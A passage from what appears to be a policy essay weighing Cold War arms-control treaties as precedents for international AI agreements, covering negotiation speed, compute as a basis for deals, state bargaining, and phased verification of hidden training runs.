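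The third difference is speed. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, so if negotiators began by accepting an American lead in models, that lead might be gone before they finished. Computing power changes more slowly, so it would be a steadier basis for a deal.

The case for using the precedents is that no other record shows how hostile great powers have agreed to limit themselves. Fujimoto and Benz choose the nuclear record for this reason, though they admit that no analogy is perfect. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows governments have been willing to accept a mechanism, but not that the mechanism would work for AI. Daley likewise borrows verification methods from arms control without assuming that the strategic situation is the same.

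The treaties are probably a better guide to bargaining than to inspection. Rivalry between states leads lagging powers to seek compensation, and it leads governments to look for whatever a treaty leaves unrestricted and to use expiry dates as leverage. That rivalry has not changed much. Whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run, however, depends on chips and software that did not exist when governments signed those treaties. Only trials can settle that, and Baker recommends starting with a small, incomplete system that governments could later expand. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly accepted inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987, four years before they agreed to them for long-range ones.
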